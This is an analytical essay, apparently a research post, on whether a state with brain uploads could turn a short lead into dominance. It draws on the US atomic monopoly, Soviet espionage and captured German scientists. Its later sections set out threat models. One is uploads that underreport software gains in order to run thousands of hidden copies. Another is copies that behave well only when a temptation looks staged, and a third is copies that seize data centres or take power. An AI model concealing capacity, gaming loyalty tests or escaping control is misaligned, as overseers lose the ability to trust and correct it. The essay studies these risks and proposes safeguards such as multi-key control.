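The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union didn't test one until August 1949. For those 49 months the United States had the world's largest economy and a monopoly on the most destructive weapon yet made, but it did not conquer the Soviet Union, disarm it or stop it from building a bomb.

This lead is a useful comparison because a state whose research went five times as fast for a year would also end that year about four years ahead.

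### A monopoly with very few bombs

The United States had only 13 bombs in 1947, according to the official count in the US Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* lists higher numbers. *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009* also covers the Soviet arsenal, using published estimates copied by the campaign group CNDP India.

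| Year | American bombs, official count | American bombs, higher count | Soviet bombs, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 | 5 |

In May 1949, a committee of American officers assessed what an atomic attack on the Soviet Union could do (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*). They assumed that bombers would strike 70 Soviet urban areas in about a month and that every bomb would reach its target. They expected the attack to cut Soviet industrial capacity temporarily by 30 to 40% and kill up to 2.7 million people. But they expected that it would not make the Soviet Union surrender, and that most Soviet citizens would become more willing to fight. They also expected that the Red Army could still advance quickly into Western Europe,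 though it would later run short of fuel.

The Soviet Union had recently lost about ten times that many people in a war it won. The committee still considered the bomb the only way to do serious damage quickly, and expected its early use to save many Allied lives. The heads of the armed forces broadly agreed, but warned that nobody could firmly predict how Soviet citizens would react.

Secrecy made American nuclear planning harder. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes Senator Brien McMahon, the new chairman of the congressional committee on atomic energy, as saying in January 1949 that he didn't know how many bombs the country had. Harmon and colleagues noted that the intelligence committee that forecast Soviet campaigns didn't know the timing or scale of the planned American attacks. A state that kept its uploads secret might also make planning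 harder for its own generals.

The American arsenal became large enough to destroy the Soviet Union only after the monopoly had ended. In *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018), the historian describes a later study by the main Russian weapons laboratory, which concluded that the United States could not have won a war with the thousand or so bombs it had in 1953. With its roughly 5,000 weapons of 1957, which included hydrogen bombs, it could have turned the Soviet Union into a radioactive desert, according to the study. By then the Soviet Union had an estimated 660 weapons.

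### War, threats and weak nerves

Some Americans wanted to attack before the nuclear monopoly ended. Gentile says that the idea of preventive war became widespread and influenced postwar military planning. Leaders were often cryptic about it because striking first went against a powerful American ideal. In August 1950, a year after the first Soviet nuclear test, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews openly called for a war to bring about peace, and the government disowned his speech.

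*Historical Trends on Preemption* suggests that moral aversion to starting a war was probably the main reason the United States did not attack the Soviet Union. Another reason it gives is the diplomat George Kennan's view that Stalin would take fewer risks than Hitler had. The officers' report suggests a more practical reason. If America had attacked, it could have lost its allies in Western Europe without forcing a Soviet surrender. A government with uploads might have fewer scruples than Truman's, but it would still need a workable plan.

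The philosopher Bertrand Russell hoped the American atomic monopoly could force the Soviet Union to accept world government, and scholars still disagree about what he was proposing. Perkins, in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, says that Russell publicly supported a form of preventive war. *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* argues that he wanted only to threaten war, in order to prevent one. The two positions might have led to the same outcome, because a state that makes such a threat must fight or back down if its rival refuses.

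Stalin probably would have refused. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that Soviet policy aimed to build a bomb quickly and to deny the United States any diplomatic benefit from having one first. Stalin said publicly that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves. He saw that the United States was sending its soldiers home, and he didn't expect another big war for 20 or 30 years. In 1948 he blockaded West Berlin, even though he had no bomb and the Americans had dozens.

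The atomic monopoly may still have gained the United States something. Stalin did not shoot down the aircraft supplying Berlin, perhaps partly because he feared atomic attack, though he also had a ruined country to rebuild. The United States did not get an agreement on controlling the bomb. Times Higher Education's *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* notes that Truman had no plan for one, and according to Holloway the American and Soviet governments hardly discussed the bomb in the ten months after Hiroshima.

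Once the Soviet Union had even a few bombs, American officers had to plan for them. In March 1951, Rumbaugh, Green and colleagues examined whether the American-led forces in Korea would have been good nuclear targets at the end of 1950, when the Soviet Union had perhaps five bombs.

### How the Soviet Union caught up

Soviet spies had delivered the main secret, that a bomb was possible, long before the American nuclear monopoly began. A British report explaining how to make one reached Moscow in October 1941. The Soviet leadership did nothing with it, partly because the German army was approaching the city. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, also suspected a trap because the information from his British spies seemed too good. A small project began in 1942 and still had about 1,000 people in early 1945. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), Soviet leaders were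 well informed about the American project on the eve of its first test but felt no urgency.

Within two weeks of the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. He told its scientific head, the physicist Igor Kurchatov, to spare no expense. By 1951 the programme employed more than 600,000 people, about 200,000 of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe. Rivals might likewise disbelieve reports of secret uploads until the state used a weapon the uploads had designed.

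Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American bomb at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium design, and Kurchatov's team copied it to save time. They finished in 1949, two years later than planned, partly because they had to shut down their first plutonium reactor for a year. The Americans were still shocked at how quickly the Soviet Union had built a bomb.

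The head of the US Atomic Energy Commission estimated that Fuchs had saved the Soviet Union between one and two years, according to the November 1950 newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. Other estimates, reported by the Federation of American Scientists, put the saving from all the spies at about two years. If spying saved one to two years, it shortened the US nuclear monopoly by between a fifth and a third, from five or six years to four. Historians are still identifying the spies. *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (The Moscow Times, 2019) describes one whose role stayed hidden for 70 years.

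Spying helped much less with the hydrogen bomb, because Fuchs passed on an early American design that didn't work. According to Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, Soviet scientists tried until early 1954 to make it practical, without success. They then found a workable design themselves and tested it in November 1955, three years after the first American test of that kind. A rival that stole an upload project's unfinished ideas might waste years in the same way.

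Other countries took longer. Britain first tested an atomic bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. British scientists had officially taken part in the American project, yet Britain finished three years after the Soviet Union, which had only spies there. The Soviet Union made up for its lack of official access with an enormous effort and an already strong community of physicists who could use what the spies sent.

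### The Germans on both sides

Both superpowers also collected German scientists, which is the closest any state has come to acquiring elite researchers in bulk. The United States brought over more than 1,600 German specialists under Operation Paperclip, and the Soviet Union took more than 2,000 in a single operation in October 1946.

Most of Germany's leading nuclear scientists had moved west to avoid the Soviet Union, but about 200 Germans worked on the Soviet atomic project. Holloway identifies Nikolaus Riehl as the key figure at the plant that made uranium metal for the reactors. Riehl was the only German to receive the Soviet Union's highest civilian honour for work on the bomb. Soviet physicists also found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. Kurchatov thought this had saved a year on their first experimental reactor, so the uranium may have helped the project nearly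 as much as a spy at Los Alamos did.

German engineers helped the Soviet Union more in rocketry, where they led the world. They helped Soviet engineers learn to build the V-2, the missile Germany had fired at London, and the Soviet Union flew its own copy in 1948. After that, Soviet designers mostly worked without the Germans, whom the government sent home during the 1950s. Historians generally credit the Germans with giving the programme a fast start, but not with the long-range missiles that followed.

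The United States got Wernher von Braun, who had led the V-2's development, and much of his team. They designed the Redstone missile for the army and later the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon, but not the country's intercontinental missiles. *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013) counts 3,234 intercontinental missiles, all of types that came mainly from American companies.

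The Soviet Union still launched the first satellite, in October 1957, about four months before a rocket from von Braun's team launched America's. The American government had first given the job to a navy project, so the delay is poor evidence about the team's ability. But it shows that a state can acquire the best people in a field and then give the work to someone else. The German engineers were also most useful at first, when they knew things their hosts didn't, and uploads of a state's own scientists would not start with that advantage.

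### Seventy years of steam

Industrial Britain's technological lead over China brought it a kind of dominance. In 1793 the Qing emperor turned down a British request for more trade, and Britain accepted the refusal. By the war of 1839 to 1842, the British had steamships that could tow warships up Chinese rivers. They won with fairly small forces, took Hong Kong and made China open five ports to trade. In 1860 British and French troops entered Beijing.

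Britain's advantage over China in the First Opium War took about 70 years to build, counting from James Watt's 1769 patent on his improved steam engine. It came from ironworks, shipyards, guns and a rich government as much as from any one invention. Even so, Britain never ruled all of China, let alone France, Russia or the United States. China also could not attack Britain at home, as any nuclear power could today.

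To gain the same advantage in one year, a state would need both its economy and its laboratories to develop about 70 times faster than Britain's did. At twice Britain's pace, roughly the speedup METR measured for AI models at Anthropic, it would need 35 years.

### Why some inventions spread faster than others

Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) argues that the spread of a new way of fighting depends on how much it costs and how much an armed force must reorganise to adopt it. Rich rivals can soon copy an innovation that needs only money, but one that requires new training and career paths may stay with its inventor for longer. The political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that weapons have become much harder to copy because they are so complex. Their example is China, which has struggled to match American stealth fighters despite extensive cyber-espionage.

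Rivals might struggle to copy an advanced weapon that uploads had designed, but they might find it easier to copy the uploads themselves. A state that stole the plans for a jet engine would still need engineers who understand it and factories that can make its parts, but it would not need to understand how an uploaded engineer works to run a stolen copy.

Some technologies spread through a whole economy before they change warfare. *Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023) treats electricity as a "general-purpose technology", one that keeps improving, has many uses and needs other technologies to change around it. American industry didn't electrify widely until the 1920s, four decades after the first practical dynamos and light bulbs. The US Navy could have started using radio in 1899, but took another 15 years to adopt it fully because senior officers feared losing authority on their own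 ships.

Forecasters have also been wrong about which weapons a new technology would produce. In 1911 a magazine predicted invisible electric currents that would blow up ammunition stores from a distance. Electricity's most important military uses turned out to be communications, lighting and aiming guns, and it also let factories mass-produce weapons. Predictions about what uploads would invent, such as a way to find every submarine, could be just as wrong.

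Ding and Dafoe argue that electricity helped countries with a strong civilian electrical industry, while others fell behind. Russia was among the first to jam enemy radio in battle, in 1904, but it had few electrical engineers and imported much of its equipment. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, the Russian army could barely communicate, the Germans had access to its marching orders, and the Germans took 100,000 prisoners.

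Russia kept up much better in submarines, which needed only a small group of skilled people. One class of Russian submarine sank eight merchant ships in the Baltic, compared with 15 for the British submarines. If Russia had lagged only because it was poor and badly run, it would have lagged as much in submarines too. This supports the explanation that Russia had too few skilled people, though it is only one comparison between two countries.

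Horowitz suggests that AI may spread quickly to armed forces everywhere and narrow the gaps between them, because private companies drive its development. Ding and Dafoe expect AI to spread more slowly, which could preserve the leader's advantage.

A few hundred uploads in a weapons laboratory would be more like the submarine. They could produce something useful quite soon, but a rival with a small group of experts might match it. An economy full of uploads would be more like electricity, which gave a lasting advantage but took decades to do so. To turn a short lead into dominance, a state needs an advantage that comes quickly and lasts, which neither case offers.

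Uploads might solve part of this problem. Before the First World War, the US Army paid an electrician-sergeant about $40 a month, while private companies paid a similar worker about $100, so the army struggled to keep its electricians. A state with cheap uploads could train one electrician and copy her as needed. That would end the skills shortage but would not address officers who saw the new technology as a threat to their authority.

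### Where speed and copying break the comparison

The six Cold War leads on Bostrom's list lasted between one and 60 months, and none let one superpower dominate the other. Norris finds that the Soviet Union eventually matched every American technical advance in nuclear weapons, and that the United States could never take advantage of its superiority.

The six leads' failure to bring dominance doesn't rule out that another lead could. If each had an independent 39% chance of bringing dominance, all six would still fail about 5% of the time (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). The same two governments held all six leads, so the cases weren't independent and are even weaker evidence than six separate cases would be.

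The early leads also didn't speed up further research in the way Shulman expects uploads to. Having an atomic bomb did not make American physicists think faster or increase their number. If uploads only made research five times as fast for a year, the American monopoly would be a reasonable guide, and a discouraging one for a state seeking a decisive advantage. But no historical case would be much of a guide if uploads made themselves a thousand times cheaper to run within that year.

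Copying uploads could help the leader even if they thought no faster than humans, because each extra copy would need only spare computers. Every American atomic bomb, by contrast, needed its own plutonium or enriched uranium, which is why the United States had only about a dozen after two years of monopoly.

An upload could help a rival that stole it just as much as the state that made it. Klaus Fuchs could give Moscow only a design, and the Soviet Union then spent four years and an enormous amount of labour turning it into a bomb. A stolen upload would be ready to work as soon as the rival could run it.

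## Whether the state could keep the copies secret, secure and loyal

A rival that stole an upload would get everything the scientist remembers, including the approaches that failed, and the skill to start on a new problem, whereas a stolen weapon design contains only what its designers wrote down. The state might not notice the theft, because its own copy would still be running.

A thief could copy the file as easily as the state could, so a single theft would end the monopoly. If the state faced one serious attempt a month and had a 95% chance of stopping each one, it would have only a 54% chance of getting through a one-year lead without a theft. These figures are invented, but a longer lead would be harder to protect because the state would have to stop more attempts.

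### How hard an upload would be to steal

The first uploads would be awkward to steal because of their size. The table below uses the earlier memory estimates and assumes the thief has either a 10-gigabit-per-second connection or a supply of 30-terabyte hard drives.

| What the thief takes | Size | Time to send it | Drives needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI model that fills 16 chips | 1.3 terabytes | 17 minutes | 1 |
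| Upload, one byte per synapse | 170 terabytes | 38 hours | 6 |
| Upload, weak synapses deleted | 2 petabytes | 19 days | 67 |
| Upload, all synapses kept | 3.5 petabytes | 32 days | 117 |
| All the images from the scan | about 1 million petabytes | 24,000 years | 32 million |

The last row assumes the resolution in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap and one byte per point. Nobody could steal that much data, but the finished upload would fit in the back of a van. The software efficiency gains that Shulman's argument relies on would also make the upload easier to steal, since an upload that needs less memory makes a smaller file.

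AI companies already have to protect files like this. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are most of what a thief needs to run it elsewhere. The usual advice is to keep the weights on as few machines as possible, give few people access to those machines and limit how much data can leave them.

A limit on outgoing data would work especially well for uploads because scientists' reports are much smaller than the files that store the uploads. If the laboratory let out only one gigabyte a day, a thief would need about 5,500 years to send out a 2-petabyte file. A secret laboratory could enforce the limit more strictly than an AI company, which has to connect its models to millions of customers. However, the people who maintain the building could still copy the drives, and the suppliers of its chips and software could build in a way around the limit.

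Encryption would protect a stored upload but not necessarily a running one. Peter Eckersley, then chief computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, said in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015) that engineers could build computers that keep data encrypted at every stage. Nobody did, he said, because such machines are less convenient to work with. Chipmakers have since added some protection of this kind. But an upload's chips would have only microseconds to exchange signals, and encrypting every message would use up some of that time.

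### What a thief would still need

A thief with the file would need about 20,000 chips to run a single copy. Large AI companies and several governments could get that many, but a criminal gang or a small country probably couldn't. The thief would also need a virtual body for the copy and the program that runs the file, including its rules for how each type of neuron behaves.

A thief who got only the wiring of a scientist's brain could store it until he was able to use it. ORF's *Digitising Consciousness and Cognitive Sovereignty* (2026), an essay from an Indian think tank, describes a similar risk for recordings from brain-computer interfaces, which someone could collect now and decode when the methods improve.

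The upload would also have to cooperate. A scientist who woke up in a foreign laboratory might refuse to work or make deliberate mistakes. But her captors could restart her from the file each time she refused, with no memory of their earlier attempts. If each new approach had an independent 2% chance of persuading her, 100 attempts would give them an 87% chance. Attempts on the same person wouldn't really be independent, and some people might never give in. However, the captors would need to succeed only once, since they could save and copy the version of her that agreed.

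A rival that obtained a copy of a scientist could also use it to work out how to approach the copies still working for the state. No intelligence service has ever had an exact duplicate of its target to practise on, but the rival could try bribes, threats and arguments on its copy until it found one that worked.

### Eckersley and Sandberg on attackers and defenders

*Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) suggests that the danger depends largely on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation seems comparatively safe if owners can keep control of their computing time, but it is more likely to destabilise relations between states if that time is easy to steal.

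Computing time matters so much because it can be used to run more uploads as workers. An upload, or someone who controls one, could break into a data centre, run more copies there and use them to break into the next. The number of copies would then depend on hacking skill rather than money. One of the paper's scenarios is called "The Attacker Always Wins", according to *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a thread on a science-fiction forum.

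The first uploads would be too big to spread easily. An upload's chips have to exchange signals so quickly that it couldn't run on thousands of scattered home computers. It would have to take over most of a data centre, and the owners would probably notice. Attackers who captured 1% of the world's AI chips, or about 400,000, could run only 20 uploads if each needed 20,000 chips, but 400,000 uploads if each needed one.

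Eckersley and Sandberg also think emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. Only a few copies could run at first, and other states would have time to respond as computers improved. In some scenarios in Sandberg's model of emulation's development, running a single brain takes more electricity than the world now produces. If computing power were plentiful, its owner could run more uploads and run them very fast. A state that wanted to dominate others would prefer plentiful computing power, as long as its rivals had much less of it.

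With today's AI data centres already built, much of the chance for a gradual start has probably gone.

Eckersley and Sandberg suggest, less confidently, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because emulation would then begin with a larger population. Scans of many people could accumulate until someone learnt how to run them. Sandberg notes that if scanning comes last, a few brains may become the templates for many emulations. That would also be a risk for the state, which would depend on the goodwill of very few people.

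In "Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?", Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg tentatively favour open research and open-source software because they see some reasons to expect that the computers running emulations can be kept secure. If so, they think open development would be safer. Publication would let several countries develop uploads at about the same time, and each could protect its own. If insecurity is deep and unavoidable, openness may be more dangerous, because published software would help any thief to run a stolen file.

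A government that wanted a monopoly would keep its work secret, since publishing would give away its lead. Good computer security makes openness safer for the world, but it would also help such a government keep its secrets.

### Leaks before the first upload

Rivals could learn a lot before there was an upload to steal. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay whose main worry is that AI developers will exploit brain research, argues that a leakproof project is implausible. Before emulating a human, researchers would produce partial emulations, such as an accurate long-term model of a single neuron, and tools for making more. Staff would change jobs and take their knowledge with them, and news that a method worked would encourage others to try it. The essay mentions Flourish, a company with $500 million that wants to find the brain's "core algorithm", so businesses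 as well as governments would be watching for leaks.

This is a good argument against keeping decades of research secret, but the state might need secrecy only for the last few steps. A rival with excellent models of neurons would still have to scan a brain, which takes about a year. Early leaks would let the rival start sooner, which would shorten the lead but not necessarily end it.

Once the uploads worked, they might keep secrets better than living scientists. An uploaded physicist can't take a job abroad or talk to a journalist unless someone connects her to an outside network. When she finishes a secret project, the state can restore a copy of her saved before she learned of it.

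### Shulman's method for keeping copies loyal

Shulman (2010) describes how an organisation could produce emulations with motives it trusts. It would put copies of one saved emulation through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, while observing their software directly. Copies from the same file start with the same loyalties, so what the testers learn about some of them applies to the rest. The organisation would let each copy work for a limited time, delete it before experience could change its values, and then start a fresh one.

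A government could test an upload's loyalty more thoroughly than a living scientist's. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon points out that testers could start the same person from the beginning again and again, so she would never get used to the tests. But even a perfect record would leave some doubt. If copies of her resisted 1,000 staged temptations, the true chance of betrayal per temptation could still be 0.3%, since someone with that rate would pass all 1,000 tests about 5% of the time. At that rate, 200 uploads who each faced one real temptation a day would commit more than one betrayal every two days on average.

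The staged temptations would also have to resemble real ones. Testers could easily pretend that a foreign agent had contacted an uploaded physicist, but they would find it harder to fake a chance to seize control of the data centre. A clever physicist who knew about the tests might behave well whenever such a chance seemed too good to be true.

The method also depends on copies that accept deletion. Shulman expects that plenty of people would. In a survey he cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought that she dies. He adds that a soldier who would give her life for her country once might do so a hundred million times, provided that other copies could carry on her projects.

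*Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving the dead for possible revival, notes that some supporters of emulation think each copy immediately becomes a separate person, whose termination is a death. One respondent argued that a faithful emulation of someone who was enthusiastic about surviving through emulation would by definition stay enthusiastic. That may be true when the copy first wakes, but people often change their minds about a sacrifice when the time comes to make it.

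The state would therefore have to choose its scientists partly for their philosophical views. If a third of eminent scientists accepted deletion and a tenth of those agreed to a destructive scan, the state would get ten recruits from a list of 300.

### Scientists have to learn

Frequent restoring would suit a clerk better than a scientist, because scientists have to remember their earlier findings. If the state trusted each copy for four weeks, and a new copy could absorb earlier research in a fifth of the time it took to do, research would stop once the project contained 20 weeks of work, because each new copy would spend all four weeks catching up. Trusting copies for longer would raise this limit but not remove it.

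The state could avoid this by starting from copies saved after each stage of learning, as Shulman suggests. But the experience that taught the upload the physics may also have changed her loyalties, so the state would have to test each new version. Salamon imagined a project with a four-year lead and a thousandfold speed-up, giving it four thousand years of thinking time to work on safety. At a speed-up of 5, a one-year lead gives each upload only five years, and testing loyalty uses chips that could otherwise do research.

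Restoring an old version also won't remove an objection to the work itself. If a physicist is appalled to discover that her research on sonar is part of a plan for a nuclear first strike, an earlier copy of her will probably be appalled too. The state could hide the purpose by giving each copy a small part of the problem, but somebody would have to put the parts together.

An emulation could also change simply because it is inaccurate. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* warns that engineers who can't work out how neurons learn may use machine learning to fill the gap. The result might behave like the scientist for 30 seconds, then slowly diverge from her as it learnt in an inhuman way, so a short loyalty test would miss the change.

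Such a divergence would also undermine the usual reasons for trusting uploads more than AI. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) lists two reasons from Bostrom: people have long experience of predicting other people, and uploads should have motives and values like ours. Both reasons depend on the upload still having a human mind after years of work.

### Uploads that refuse

An upload might also decide it no longer wanted the job. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) asks whether an emulation would have to honour a contract that only the original person signed. If courts ruled that the contract didn't bind the upload, the state would have to negotiate with it. Deleting a copy to replace it with a more loyal one might also be murder if courts treated every copy as a person.

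Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain* warns that an emulation without any legal status could be at the mercy of people who wanted to edit its mind. Legal rights would therefore take away the state's strongest methods of control, so a government would have a motive to deny its uploads those rights or hide them from the courts. Salamon allows that moral objections might prevent such close control.

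Officials could threaten a scientist into working, but not into having good ideas. They would struggle to tell whether she was stuck or hiding the answer, because they couldn't do her research themselves. Twenty copies of her would probably make the same decision about whether to cooperate. If the workforce were copied from ten people, the state could lose a tenth of its research when one person's copies stopped cooperating. It could restore an older version of her, but would lose whatever she had learnt since.

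Shulman suggests that copies may be loyal to one another, because someone who cares about all her future selves will want them to care about each other and may accept training that makes this more likely. This loyalty would make a team of copies easier to run while they supported the state's aims, but much harder to divide if they turned against it.

### Uploads that take power

*Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, Scientific American's review of Hanson's book, says that large numbers of fast uploads might outpace humanity and take control. Eckersley told Open Philanthropy that uploads might gain power more easily than rich people do, because a billionaire who leads badly will probably fail to build a successful organisation. An upload with a thousand times the resources could run a thousand times as many copies of itself, all with the same goal. Salamon thinks that a single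 family of copies might take over through business or hacking.

Two hundred uploads in a sealed building would be far from that. They would have no money, factories or soldiers, and someone outside could turn off the power. The danger would grow if the state let them improve the software that runs them, which is the work most likely to give the state a decisive advantage.

Suppose the uploads made the software that runs them 1,000 times more efficient but reported only a 900-fold gain. The state would think its chips could run 180,000 uploads when they could run 200,000, leaving room for 20,000 secret copies. Human programmers might never find them, since people at Anthropic already review only a tiny fraction of what their AI agents do. If officials became suspicious, stopping the uploads would mean giving up the research that kept the state ahead.

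### Who would command the uploads

Perfectly obedient copies would pose a different danger, because Shulman's tests can select for any loyalty the testers want. An official in charge of the tests could keep only the versions loyal to him. Eckersley's list of the risks from emulation includes people with dangerous personalities using it to gain power.

Shulman imagines copies of one trusted version filling an entire army, bureaucracy and police force, perhaps with one copy to watch every other resident. Such a force could protect a liberal democratic constitution or enforce permanent totalitarian rule. The first 200 uploads would be too few to police a town, but if each upload needed only one chip, 4 million chips could run one upload for every 75 people in a country of 300 million. That is a far higher ratio than most countries have of police officers to residents.

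A dictator today needs many people to obey him, and they may refuse. A commenter in *A world of competing human emulations*, an online discussion, argues that democracy is stable partly because the public could overthrow the government. Emulations on private servers couldn't do that, so the commenter expects governments to eventually stop defending emulations' rights, and thinks everyone else would face the same danger if governments had armies of drones. A leader with uploaded scientists, officials and police would also need living citizens less.

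Dividing control among several people would help. Eckersley discussed shutdown codes for military drones that would require several keys out of a larger set. A state could likewise give nine keys to different branches of government and require five of them to start, alter or delete an upload. Eckersley warned that thieves can steal keys and that whoever operates a machine can often disable its safeguards. He also thought that requiring human approval for drone attacks would probably not help in a coup.

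Independent oversight might be weak as well. The American court that supervises the National Security Agency's surveillance meets in secret, and Eckersley said in 2015 that it had mostly approved what the agency asked for, often without knowing the details. He also thought the United States protected whistleblowers badly, especially those with security clearances. An upload project would be at least as secret as the agency's surveillance, and harder for a judge to understand.

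The precautions against theft could make a takeover easier. If only a few people have access to the uploads, there is less chance that one of them is a spy, but fewer people would have to agree before they could use the uploads for themselves.

Shulman proposes a form of inspection for treaties between states that don't trust each other, and it might reduce this conflict too. Teams containing copies from each side would jointly inspect everyone, send only short public messages and regularly be reset to a saved version, so that they couldn't carry off secrets. A parliament could use its own uploads to inspect the government's in the same way, though they would take some of the places the state wanted for scientists. The parliament would have to arrange this before the first uploads worked, and if the project was secret, most members might not know there was anything to inspect.
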